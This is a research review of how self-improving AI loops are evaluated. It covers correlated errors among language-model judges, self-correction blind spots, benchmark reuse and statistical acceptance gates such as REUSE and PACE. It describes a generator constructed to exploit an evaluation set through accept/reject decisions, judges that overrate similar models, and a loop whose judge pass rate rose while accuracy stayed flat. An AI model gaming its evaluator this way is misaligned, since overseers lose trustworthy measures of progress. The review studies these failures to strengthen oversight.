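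Voting helped here too, but unevenly. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. Grouping reduced the average from 387 failures per program to 131 per group, so the remaining 5,452 groups averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. The benefit seems to have been nearly all or nothing, depending on whether two members of a group had the same fault. In a self-improvement loop, a second system's review may likewise help greatly with most faults but not with those that both systems share.

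### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Both of those experiments used a single program, so they cannot show how widespread shared errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses three larger datasets. Two come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

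For the multiple-choice data, the measure is how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, against 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, it was 42%, against 13% at random.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the answer. Part of the excess overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. In a loop that relies on one model to check another, the evaluator misses the error whichever explanation is right.

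Models from the same company agreed more on their errors in both leaderboard datasets, and models with the same base architecture also did on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. The Helm regression predicts agreement of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy and about 0.74 for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02 to the predicted agreement.

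Counting how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, would be simpler but misleading. Suppose four models answer ten questions with options A to D, and the right answer is always A.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | B |
| Model Q | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | C | A |
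| Model R | A | A | A | A | A | B | C | D | B | C |
| Model S | A | A | A | A | D | B | C | D | B | A |

P and Q agree on eight questions, and so do R and S. But P and Q agree only because both are usually right. If P graded Q's answers, it would catch Q's one mistake. R and S are each right half the time and give the same wrong answer on four questions, so R would accept four of S's five mistakes.

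Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by asking how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies imply. If the accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and each question has $k$ options, two independent models would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1}$$

The similarity score is the excess of the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ over this rate, as a share of the largest possible excess:

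$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For P and Q, chance agreement is 0.813 and the score is −0.07, so they are about as similar as independent models. For R and S, chance agreement is 0.333 and the score is 0.70. Goel and colleagues' full measure, CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

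Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used. They sorted the models into five accuracy bands and compared only models from different developers within each band. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the cause remains unclear.

### Three reasons a model may pass its own mistake

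A model that checks its own work may miss a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, in which case it would miss the same mistake in anyone's work. It may instead favour text that resembles its own. Or it may continue from an error it has already written, even though it would correct the same error in someone else's work. Supplying new information addresses the first problem and using a different judge addresses the second, while the third may need only a fresh prompt.

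*Verification Mirage* found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Findings like this do not distinguish between the three, because a model is likely to be worst at recognising its own errors even if it has no preference for its own writing.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates a model's reluctance to correct its own errors from a lack of knowledge. It places the same error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in a message from the user, and keeps the rest of the text identical. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have had the knowledge to correct it in its own answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is the relative drop in accuracy when the error moves from the user's message to the model's answer. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the blind spot is $1-20/80$, or 75%.

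The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. The blind spot appeared even on trivial sums.

Tsui traces the blind spot to the example conversations that developers use to fine-tune models, which rarely contain corrections. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training, which is strong evidence that the models already had the ability to correct these errors but were not using it.

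Reluctance explains much less about why models miss the mistakes they make without prompting. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual questions, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, although Tsui notes that the test cannot establish this. An evaluator that receives each candidate in a new prompt already sees the work as if it came from a user, so reducing reluctance would do little for it. It would matter more for an agent that reviews its work in the conversation where it wrote it.

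Evidence on preference is weaker, at least for code. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to write functions and then to judge their own functions, one another's and some by human programmers. Test suites determined which functions were correct. All eight models are now old. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. On Python, it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

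GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code slightly more than other models' code, but the effect size was negligible. The other four judges that performed reasonably well showed no such bias. Poor judgement of code in general was a much bigger problem than favouritism.

Crupi and colleagues also report that every judge underrated human-written code, and suggest that such code may look less natural to a language model. This is hard to confirm because they kept only problems whose human solution passes its tests, so a judge could underrate the human code but never overrate it. A fairer comparison uses only correct Java code, where GPT-4-turbo still rejected 47% of the human functions, compared with 28% of all correct functions. But the human functions cover every problem, including any that the models could not solve, so difficulty may explain some of the gap.

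Another test in the same study shows that an evaluator's detection rate for inserted bugs is a poor guide to how well it will catch its generator's own errors. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and used a tool to insert a bug into each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, whereas GPT-4-turbo had rejected a far smaller share of the faulty code that models had written. Part of this success came from a tendency to reject code whether or not it was faulty. When the researchers rewrote the same functions without changing their behaviour, GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. Artificial bugs may also be easier to spot than the mistakes models actually make.

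### When a model agrees with itself

Developers might hope to find a good self-checker by choosing a model whose judgments agree with what it generates. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this agreement in ten models, using 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid. The score is the rate at which the two steps agree, adjusted so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Scores varied widely between models, and accuracy on the original questions did not explain the variation.

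A further test used a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models whose two roles agreed more also repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for their scores on medical exam questions. A model can apply the same wrong idea when it writes and when it checks, so its agreement with itself can be mistaken for confirmation.

The finding is only suggestive, since it rests mainly on differences among ten models. Within a single model, self-agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. One of the twelve tests, which requires a right answer with incomplete reasoning, accounts for much of the association. Some models may tend to answer yes, which would raise their self-agreement even without a stable grasp of the concept.

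### How much a judge from another family helps

The usual remedy for shared errors is a judge from another model family, meaning one with a different developer or base architecture, and this does reduce them. On Hugging Face, the regression by Kim and colleagues puts agreement when both models err at about 0.54 for two otherwise average models that share a company and architecture, and at about 0.40 for two that share neither. Random picking would give 0.13, so changing both features removes about a third of the agreement above chance. On Helm, where the regression includes company but not architecture, changing company removes only about a twelfth. These comparisons are among existing models, so they indicate what changing the judge might achieve but do not measure its effect.

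How often a judge accepts wrong answers depends on its accuracy as well as on how often it agrees with the generator when both err. A judge that marks answers against its own accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same wrong choice. If it gets half of the generator's missed questions wrong and chooses the same option in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the generator's errors. A more accurate judge that gets only 30% of those questions wrong, but chooses the same option in 74% of those cases, would accept 22%. The more accurate judge is the better check even though its errors are more correlated with the generator's, but that correlation makes the improvement smaller than the gain in accuracy suggests.

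Kim and colleagues tested models as judges by using one model's answers as the key for grading all the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. In a self-improvement loop, if the incumbent and the judge share an error, a candidate that fixes it would lose a point, so the correction could look like a regression.

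No judge in that exercise read another model's prose, so a preference for style cannot explain the result. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without reference solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, including models from other families. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged models' accuracy, similarity and score still had a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that proving cause would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

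Some pairs of models from different companies barely differ in their errors. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

A judge from another model family is also unlikely to help when the instructions are unclear, because it may well misread them in the same way. Crupi and colleagues attributed 27% of the wrongly accepted functions they inspected to ambiguous requirements, and Ron and colleagues found recurring faults around ambiguous parts of their specification. Rewriting the requirement or adding a worked example could help more than changing the judge.

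Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error of each pair of judge and model against known answers. For a loop, this would mean collecting wrong outputs from its own generator, having people or reliable tests label them, and counting how many each possible judge accepts. The count would show which judge accepts the fewest of the generator's wrong outputs, though it would not separate the effects of missing knowledge and preference.

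### Why one pass does not predict many rounds

Even that count would describe only the generator's current outputs. Nobody in these experiments selected the answers a judge liked and then produced new ones from them. The rates therefore apply to mistakes a generator makes without this selection, and a self-improvement loop may change which mistakes are common.

Suppose a generator's faults fall into ten equally common kinds, and two judges each miss 10% of its faulty outputs. The first judge misses 10% of each kind, while the second misses every fault of one kind and catches all the others. Both get the same score on a single-pass test. Suppose the generator then learns from the outputs that pass, so that its next faults resemble the ones its judge accepted. The first judge accepted a mixture of all ten kinds, so it will again miss about 10% of the faults, but the second accepted only the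 kind it never catches, so it will miss all of them.

The example assumes that the generator copies accepted faults perfectly, which no real system does. A real generator might copy them only weakly, or lose them through unrelated changes. Finding out which happens requires an experiment in which the judge's verdicts shape what the generator produces next.

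## Experiments on loops that reuse one benchmark

In a loop that selects by benchmark score, the generator uses earlier candidates' results to write a new candidate, which the loop then scores on the same tasks. This *adaptive reuse* breaks an assumption behind ordinary significance tests, which are valid only if the candidate was chosen without knowledge of earlier results from the test data.

Suppose a loop starts with 101 rules that answer yes/no questions at random, and tests each rule on the same 1,000 questions. It reverses every rule that scored below 50%, then combines all 101 into one candidate by majority vote. On new questions, this candidate is right half the time. On the original 1,000, it scores about 60%, whereas the best individual rule would score about 54%. Each rule's score reveals a little about the answers to those questions, and the majority vote combines the information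 from all 101 scores. Correcting for 102 comparisons would not expose the problem, because 60% is more than six standard deviations above the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike the null loop, which shows false progress through luck and selection alone, this loop also uses its earlier scores to build the candidate.

Most later remedies come from two papers published in 2015. *The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a method that lets an analyst query protected data many times but limits what each answer reveals. If the training data and the protected data give similar answers, the analyst sees only the training answer. Otherwise, the analyst sees the protected-data answer with random noise added. *The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, applies a similar idea to public competitions, using a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous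 best.

### How REUSE limits what the generator learns

Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to self-improving systems in a method called REUSE. They separate three sources of false acceptance: picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and *adaptive dependence*, in which later candidates are built from earlier results on the same tasks. Only adaptive dependence would disappear if every round used fresh tasks.

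REUSE keeps one evaluation set for the whole run and compares each candidate with the incumbent using the paired sign test described earlier. The generator receives no scores or task results from this set, only whether the loop accepted a candidate and which one. It can use separate development data without restriction.

This restriction makes it possible to count everything the generator could have learned. Suppose a loop tests eight candidates a round and has accepted two in its first ten rounds. The two acceptances could have fallen in any of 45 pairs of rounds, and each could have been any of eight candidates, so there are $45 \times 8^2 = 2{,}880$ possible histories. For any one history fixed in advance, the generator's next candidates do not depend on the evaluation tasks, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE sets a threshold strict enough to cover every possible history at once.

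At round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ candidates a round, each comparison may go wrong with a probability of at most

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted risk for the whole run, here 5%. The binomial coefficient and $K^p$ count the histories, and one more factor of $K$ covers the candidates in the current round. The other terms spread the risk over rounds and acceptances so that the total never exceeds $\alpha$. Half of each $\delta_{t,p}$ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

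With eight candidates, the limit falls from 0.0016 in the first round to about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ in round 100 after three acceptances. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points to about 6, for 2,000 tasks and a candidate whose outcomes differ from the incumbent's on 10% of them.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change accepted during the run improves the average score over all tasks of the relevant kind. The proof assumes that the evaluation tasks are a random sample, drawn independently of the generator, the development data and the starting system. It also assumes that the results on those tasks reach the generator only through the decisions to accept or reject changes.

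The independence assumption is hard to meet with a public benchmark. A language model that was trained on the tasks could propose changes that suit them, even without access to the scores. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem is about the average of what the evaluator measures. An accepted change can still make the system fail particular tasks it used to pass, and if the evaluator misses some failures, the guarantee applies to the flawed score.

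Sun and colleagues construct a generator that exploits an evaluation set using only accept-or-reject decisions. It attaches a neutral change to each small real improvement. The neutral change helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others, so an acceptance suggests that the neutral change happens to suit this evaluation set. After collecting enough of these neutral changes, the generator combines them into one candidate that has a large apparent gain but no true one. For one broad class of acceptance rules, the candidate will almost certainly be accepted unless the threshold has risen roughly as fast as REUSE's does. The construction uses graded scores, so it does not show how strict a rule must be for pass/fail tasks.

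### Fewer false acceptances, same final performance

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a loop that improves a conventional machine learning program, which predicts from map data whether a patch of land has a certain type of forest. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposes up to eight new configurations, each changing at most two settings. Under all the rules, the model receives results from 20,000 development examples. Each rule then accepts or rejects changes based on a separate set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, which stays the same throughout the run. Another 50,000 examples form the protected test. An accepted change counts as a false acceptance if it does not improve results on those 50,000 examples.

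The table gives results for each rule over 30 runs with 2,000 reused examples. "Best of $K$" accepts the highest-scoring candidate in a round if it beats the incumbent. "Elite" uses the same test but builds on one of the four best versions so far. "Bonferroni" divides a 5% risk equally among the 1,600 possible comparisons. The last column shows how much the reused examples overstate the final gain.

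| Rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances | True final gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of $K$ | 13.0 | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Elite | 14.3 | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine style | 6.4 | 34 of 193 (17.6%) | 3.89 | 0.06 |
| PACE style | 6.4 | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

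Rules that accept any positive gain were wrong about one time in five, and more data helped little. With 10,000 examples, best of $K$ still made 71 false acceptances. REUSE made none at either dataset size. It also made none among another 317 acceptances in runs that varied how it spreads its risk.

But the simplest rule, best of $K$, did just as well in the end, gaining 7.04 points to REUSE's 7.02. With 10,000 examples, both gained 7.19. On these results, a developer who cared only about the final score would have no reason to prefer REUSE.

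One explanation is that the false acceptances did little damage. The worst change that best of $K$ accepted lowered the score by 0.89 points, and four out of five accepted changes were real improvements. A test on 2,000 examples misses small losses but catches large ones, so the real gains easily outweighed the mistakes. Many loops for language model agents select changes using 60 tasks or fewer, and much larger losses can go undetected with so few tasks.

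The search was also narrow. Every candidate was a setting of the same eleven fields. The same final gains, such as 7.24 and 7.37, recur across many runs and rules, so different searches probably ended at the same configurations. When a loop can reach only a few good configurations, it can make several wrong choices and still end at one of them.

REUSE reached its total in fewer, larger steps than best of $K$, gaining about 2.2 points per acceptance compared with 0.5. Its final gains also varied more, ranging from 4.80 to 10.80 points, compared with 5.45 to 7.37 for best of $K$. Compared run by run, best of $K$ finished ahead 14 times, REUSE 13 times, and they tied three times. Four REUSE runs gained more than 9 points and raised its average, so the equal means do not show that the two rules are interchangeable.

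The methods compared also differ in more than their acceptance rule. REUSE lets the generator improve a draft on the development examples and submits the draft only when it looks clearly better there. In one set of ten runs, it consulted the reused set only about four times in 200 rounds, which saves most of the risk budget. With one candidate per submission, the limit at the fourth submission after two acceptances is 0.007%, which is strict but workable. A variant that tested a candidate on the reused set in every round accepted only one change per run with 2,000 examples. REUSE's good final score therefore depends on having 20,000 other examples to search with, and few agent loops have close to that many.

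In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the final test, Sun and colleagues weakened the screening on development data so that poor drafts would get through, then ran the loop with and without the test. With it, the loop rejected all nine drafts that were no better than the incumbent. Without it, the loop wrongly accepted drafts six times in ten runs, and the worst of these lowered the score by 0.56 points. Final performance was again similar in both conditions.

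So the reason for strict acceptance in this setting is to avoid harms that the score leaves out. A useless change makes the system more complicated and may make it worse in ways the benchmark does not measure. It also makes the record of the run misleading, since a reader would think that 13 changes had helped when two or three did nothing or made things worse.

### Two other statistical gates

The "PACE style" rule in the table simplifies the method in *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), which offers a different kind of guarantee. *PACE* turns each decision into a series of bets. The loop starts with a stake of 1 and compares the candidate with the incumbent one task at a time, ignoring tasks on which both succeed or both fail. On the rest, the stake grows by half when the candidate wins and shrinks by half when it loses. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the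 tasks run out first.

A candidate that is no better than the incumbent cannot expect to profit from fair bets, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This limit holds no matter when the loop stops, unlike the error rate of an ordinary significance test. Clear cases finish quickly. Eight straight wins are enough, or ten wins after an initial loss.

The fixed bet makes PACE poor at finding small improvements. At this bet size, a candidate's stake typically grows only if it wins more than about 63% of the tasks that count. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its stake tends to shrink, and the loop would reject it more than half the time even with unlimited tasks. A smaller bet would find more small improvements but take longer to accept obvious ones.

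ZayxShawn tested the method on loops that edit the instructions for three small language models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The main task was school mathematics. Each loop reused 40 problems to make its decisions, and another 120 formed the protected test. In one version, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful line, so that removing it was a known improvement. On the two larger models, the usual rule, which accepts any rise in the score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these acceptances were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement. Both rules still gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model the same gain of 57 points, another case in which false acceptances did not lower the final score.

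In another version of the experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, while PACE accepted fewer than one per run. Under the usual rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points on the protected test (±3.0 across three runs). For the largest model, every accepted change was false, but its protected score ended where it began. A high rate of false acceptance therefore doesn't show whether a model got worse or stayed the same.

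PACE's 5% limit applies to a single candidate and assumes that the candidate was not fitted to the tasks. As ZayxShawn points out, it does not cover the whole run, and the effect of reusing the tasks is left to experiment. In the forest experiment, a 5% limit on each of 1,600 comparisons would allow an average of up to 80 useless candidates per run. The PACE-style rule made only four false acceptances in 30 runs, far fewer than its guarantee allows.

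Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk for a whole run. Each candidate that reaches the final test uses up part of a fixed budget, whether or not it passes. With a total risk of $\delta$, one suitable schedule gives the $k$-th test

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares add up to no more than $\delta$ however long the run continues. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the hundredth gets 0.0005%. The loop must finalize each candidate before drawing the results that will test it, so this guarantee needs fresh evidence, whereas REUSE needs restricted feedback.

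Testing on fresh evidence can require many samples. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that is always sufficient for one simple test. By this formula, about 51,000 paired results are enough to accept a true 2-point improvement 80% of the time at the first test, and about 113,000 are enough at the hundredth. Tests that use ties need fewer, but the number still grows during the run.

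A loop can draw its fresh results at random from a fixed pool of tasks, even if some tasks repeat. The guarantee then applies only to the average over that pool, so a loop could satisfy the test and still overfit the benchmark.

Wu and colleagues measured how often a weaker rule goes wrong, using a problem for which they could calculate every true effect in advance. The system estimates the area under 36 curves and chooses among seven levels of precision. A rule that screened each change on only eight sampled tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs at one of the two error tolerances. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2021), who call the problem *bio-creep* in their work on medical prediction software. Bio-creep is the gradual decline that follows when regulators approve a series of updates, each of which looks no worse than the last.

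The three methods make different promises:

| Method | What it limits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting one particular useless candidate | A candidate not fitted to the test tasks |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The chance of any false acceptance in a run | Fresh results for every candidate tested |
| REUSE | The chance of any false acceptance in a run | An independent evaluation set, with only decisions reported back |

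### Smaller gains and actual losses

An acceptance rule can prevent false acceptances on one kind of task and still let the system get worse at others. Experiments can show this by reporting both a development score, measured on the tasks used to select changes, and a protected score, measured on new tasks. The system has regressed only if its protected score falls below its starting point. If the development score rises 10 points and the protected score rises 3, the system has improved, but by less than the development score suggests.

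*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares loops that change an agent's *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed language model, here Claude Opus 4.8. Each loop uses 120 legal tasks from a benchmark called Harvey LAB to select changes. The researchers then test the final harness on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work. The table shows the change from the starting harness, in points, for four published methods, a loop without special safeguards, and RRSI, which adds safeguards to that loop.

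| Method | Tasks used for selection | New tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| No safeguards | +3.4 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

Overfitting to the specific tasks used for tuning was mild, since every method kept more than half of its gain on new tasks from the same benchmark. The gains mostly disappeared on three other benchmarks that test different kinds of work, where two methods had losses. TTHE got worse on all three, by 0.8, 1.8 and 2.5 points, while AHE got worse on two and improved on one.

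TTHE would have passed a protected test made of new Harvey LAB tasks, with a gain almost as large as on the tasks used for selection. That result might satisfy a developer who wanted a legal assistant, but a developer who wanted a general office agent and relied on this test would have accepted a regression.

The smaller differences may well be noise. AHE and RRSI gained more on the 40 new tasks than on the 120 used to select them, which overfitting cannot explain. TTHE's losses are more convincing because they are all in the same direction, but they are still small.

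The loop without safeguards reached the second-highest selection score in the table, but it used 3.80 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness. Part of its gain may therefore come from the model reading and writing more. Xia and colleagues cite *Rethinking the evaluation of harness evolution for agents* (2026), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, among studies that found that some apparent improvements came from using more tokens and others from fitting to particular tasks.

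RRSI adds safeguards to both the proposal and selection steps of the loop. As the run continues, it allows fewer edits in each proposal, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. A critic model reads every proposal before scoring and rejects those that mention task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. RRSI also scores the unchanged starting harness several times to estimate the noise, then rejects any candidate that falls below the best result so far by more than that noise margin. Measuring from the best result, rather than from the current version, stops a series of small losses from adding up. Larger gains must also justify any extra tokens the candidate uses.

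Removing the limits on proposals cut the average score on the other benchmarks from 43.6 to 41.9, and removing the limits on acceptance cut it to 41.0. Removing both cut it to 40.3, barely above the starting harness at 39.7. The score on the selection tasks rose as the safeguards were removed, so a developer who compared these versions by that score would have chosen the one with no safeguards, which had the lowest average of the four on the other benchmarks.

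Even with the safeguards, gains are smaller on other tasks. In a coding experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the fixed model, RRSI gained 14.1 points on the benchmark it used for selection and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points, so scores still rose on both benchmarks with either model. The gap between the gains doesn't directly measure overfitting, because Claude already solved 82% of SWE-bench Verified and had little room to improve, and because faulty tasks in a benchmark can limit the highest score any agent can reach.

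*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Earlier systems usually edit an agent after studying one failed attempt. The new system also lets the generator compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. A weakness that appears on several tasks is more likely to be a general defect than an accident of one problem. The loop raised a Qwen model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around the model.

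When Liu and colleagues ran the same code with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 96.9% on Polyglot. This is good evidence that the code does not depend on quirks of the Qwen model, but weaker evidence against overfitting, since the benchmark is still Polyglot. When choosing what to test next, the loop also favours tasks that some earlier agent failed. This helps it find weaknesses but concentrates testing on the hardest part of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues report that the improvements also carry over to unseen benchmarks, which is a more relevant test of overfitting.

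*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a stress test at the opposite extreme. The agent answers questions from a set of paragraphs, only some of which are relevant. The loop can change how the agent selects paragraphs and what it stores in memory. It uses the same 20 examples to suggest changes and to judge them, and it accepts any change that raises the score. Another 100 examples form the test set. Averaged over five runs, the score on the 20 examples rose by 24.44 points, but the gain on the test set was smaller. The memory stores cases and feedback from earlier tasks, so repeating the same 20 tasks can fill it with material about them.

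Only a few of these experiments found performance losses, and exaggerated gains are much more common. The smallest model in the PACE experiment declined on new problems of the same kind because its loop kept acting on noise. TTHE, like the electrocardiogram loop ECG-RSI, declined on benchmarks that the loop had not used in making its choices, and a stricter test on the original tasks might not have prevented that.

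### Why overfitting is often mild

Theory allows much worse overfitting than researchers usually find. Two studies from 2019 examined benchmarks that people had reused for years. In one of them, *Do ImageNet classifiers generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. If the progress had come from fitting the old test, the later models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

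Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Contestants see their scores on one set of examples during a competition, and a separate set decides the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, even though contestants had submitted many versions.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge this evidence, and their own results fit it. After 200 rounds, best of $K$ overstated a 7-point gain by less than half a point. But self-improvement loops may be more prone to overstating gains than human researchers are. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, while the stress test used 20 examples and the PACE experiments used 40. A loop can also act on every small change in the score, whereas a person might dismiss the change or ask why an idea should work.

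Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer an explanation that their title summarizes: *What fits (into few tokens) doesn't overfit*. The reasoning behind it resembles REUSE's counting of histories. If a change takes only $b$ bits to describe to someone who has never seen the benchmark, it is one of at most $2^b$ possible changes. With $n$ independent tasks scored from 0 to 1, there is at least a 95% chance that the benchmark overstates none of them by more than

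$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln 20}{2n}}$$

On 2,000 tasks, this limit is about 10 points for a change of 50 bits and 42 points for one of 1,000 bits. Real overstatement is usually far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case. The limit grows with the size of the change because a long memory or a file of special cases has much more room to encode the answers to particular tasks than a short, general instruction such as "run the tests before submitting". The stress test with 20 examples allowed that kind of memory.

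The same reasoning explains why restricting feedback helps. In a run of 200 rounds with eight candidates each, three acceptances can happen in about 670 million ways, so the decisions convey only about 29 bits of information. A generator given every score and every failed task gets far more. ELITE (2026) restricts feedback further by exploring without benchmark scores. The exploration therefore cannot fit those scores, but using the benchmark to choose among its results would reintroduce selection.

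## Experiments on loops steered by a model's own judgement

Most of those loops scored attempts against known answers or tests. Tasks such as writing a report or a research paper have neither, so some loops use a language model's judgement as the score. A generator model makes several attempts and a judge model ranks them. The loop then either keeps the top-ranked attempt or trains the generator to produce more like it. The judge is often the same model as the generator.

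A biased judge does more harm when a loop repeatedly uses its verdicts to select answers. Suppose a judge accepts one wrong answer in ten, and the generator faces a problem it cannot solve. A single attempt has a 10% chance of passing. If the loop makes 16 attempts and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is 81%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Training the generator on the answers that passed raises the chance further.

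### Overoptimised reward models

Researchers first measured this effect in systems that learn from human preferences. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed more labels than people could supply, so they used a second reward model instead of people as the "gold standard". As they optimised the language model's score on the ordinary reward model, its gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which further gains in the training score reduce the true score.

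For reinforcement learning, the curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in the gold-standard score, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model, and $d$ measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's (the square root of a standard measure, the KL divergence). The peak comes at about 37% of the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared, whatever the constants are. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In both studies, though, the measure of true quality was itself a model's judgement.

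### A pass rate that rose while accuracy stood still

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a judge-driven loop on school mathematics, where a program could check the answers exactly. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then read each answer with its working and scored it from 0 to 1, without a reference answer. Where it accepted one answer and rejected another, the loop trained it to prefer the accepted one. Each run had two rounds, and Zhou ran the experiment three times with different random seeds. Another 1,319 questions formed a protected test, and the loop had no access to the results of the exact check.

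The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The model had not clearly regressed, but a developer who saw only the judge's scores would have recorded a 22-point gain for a model that was no better. Accuracy never showed the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. When the loop was extended to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

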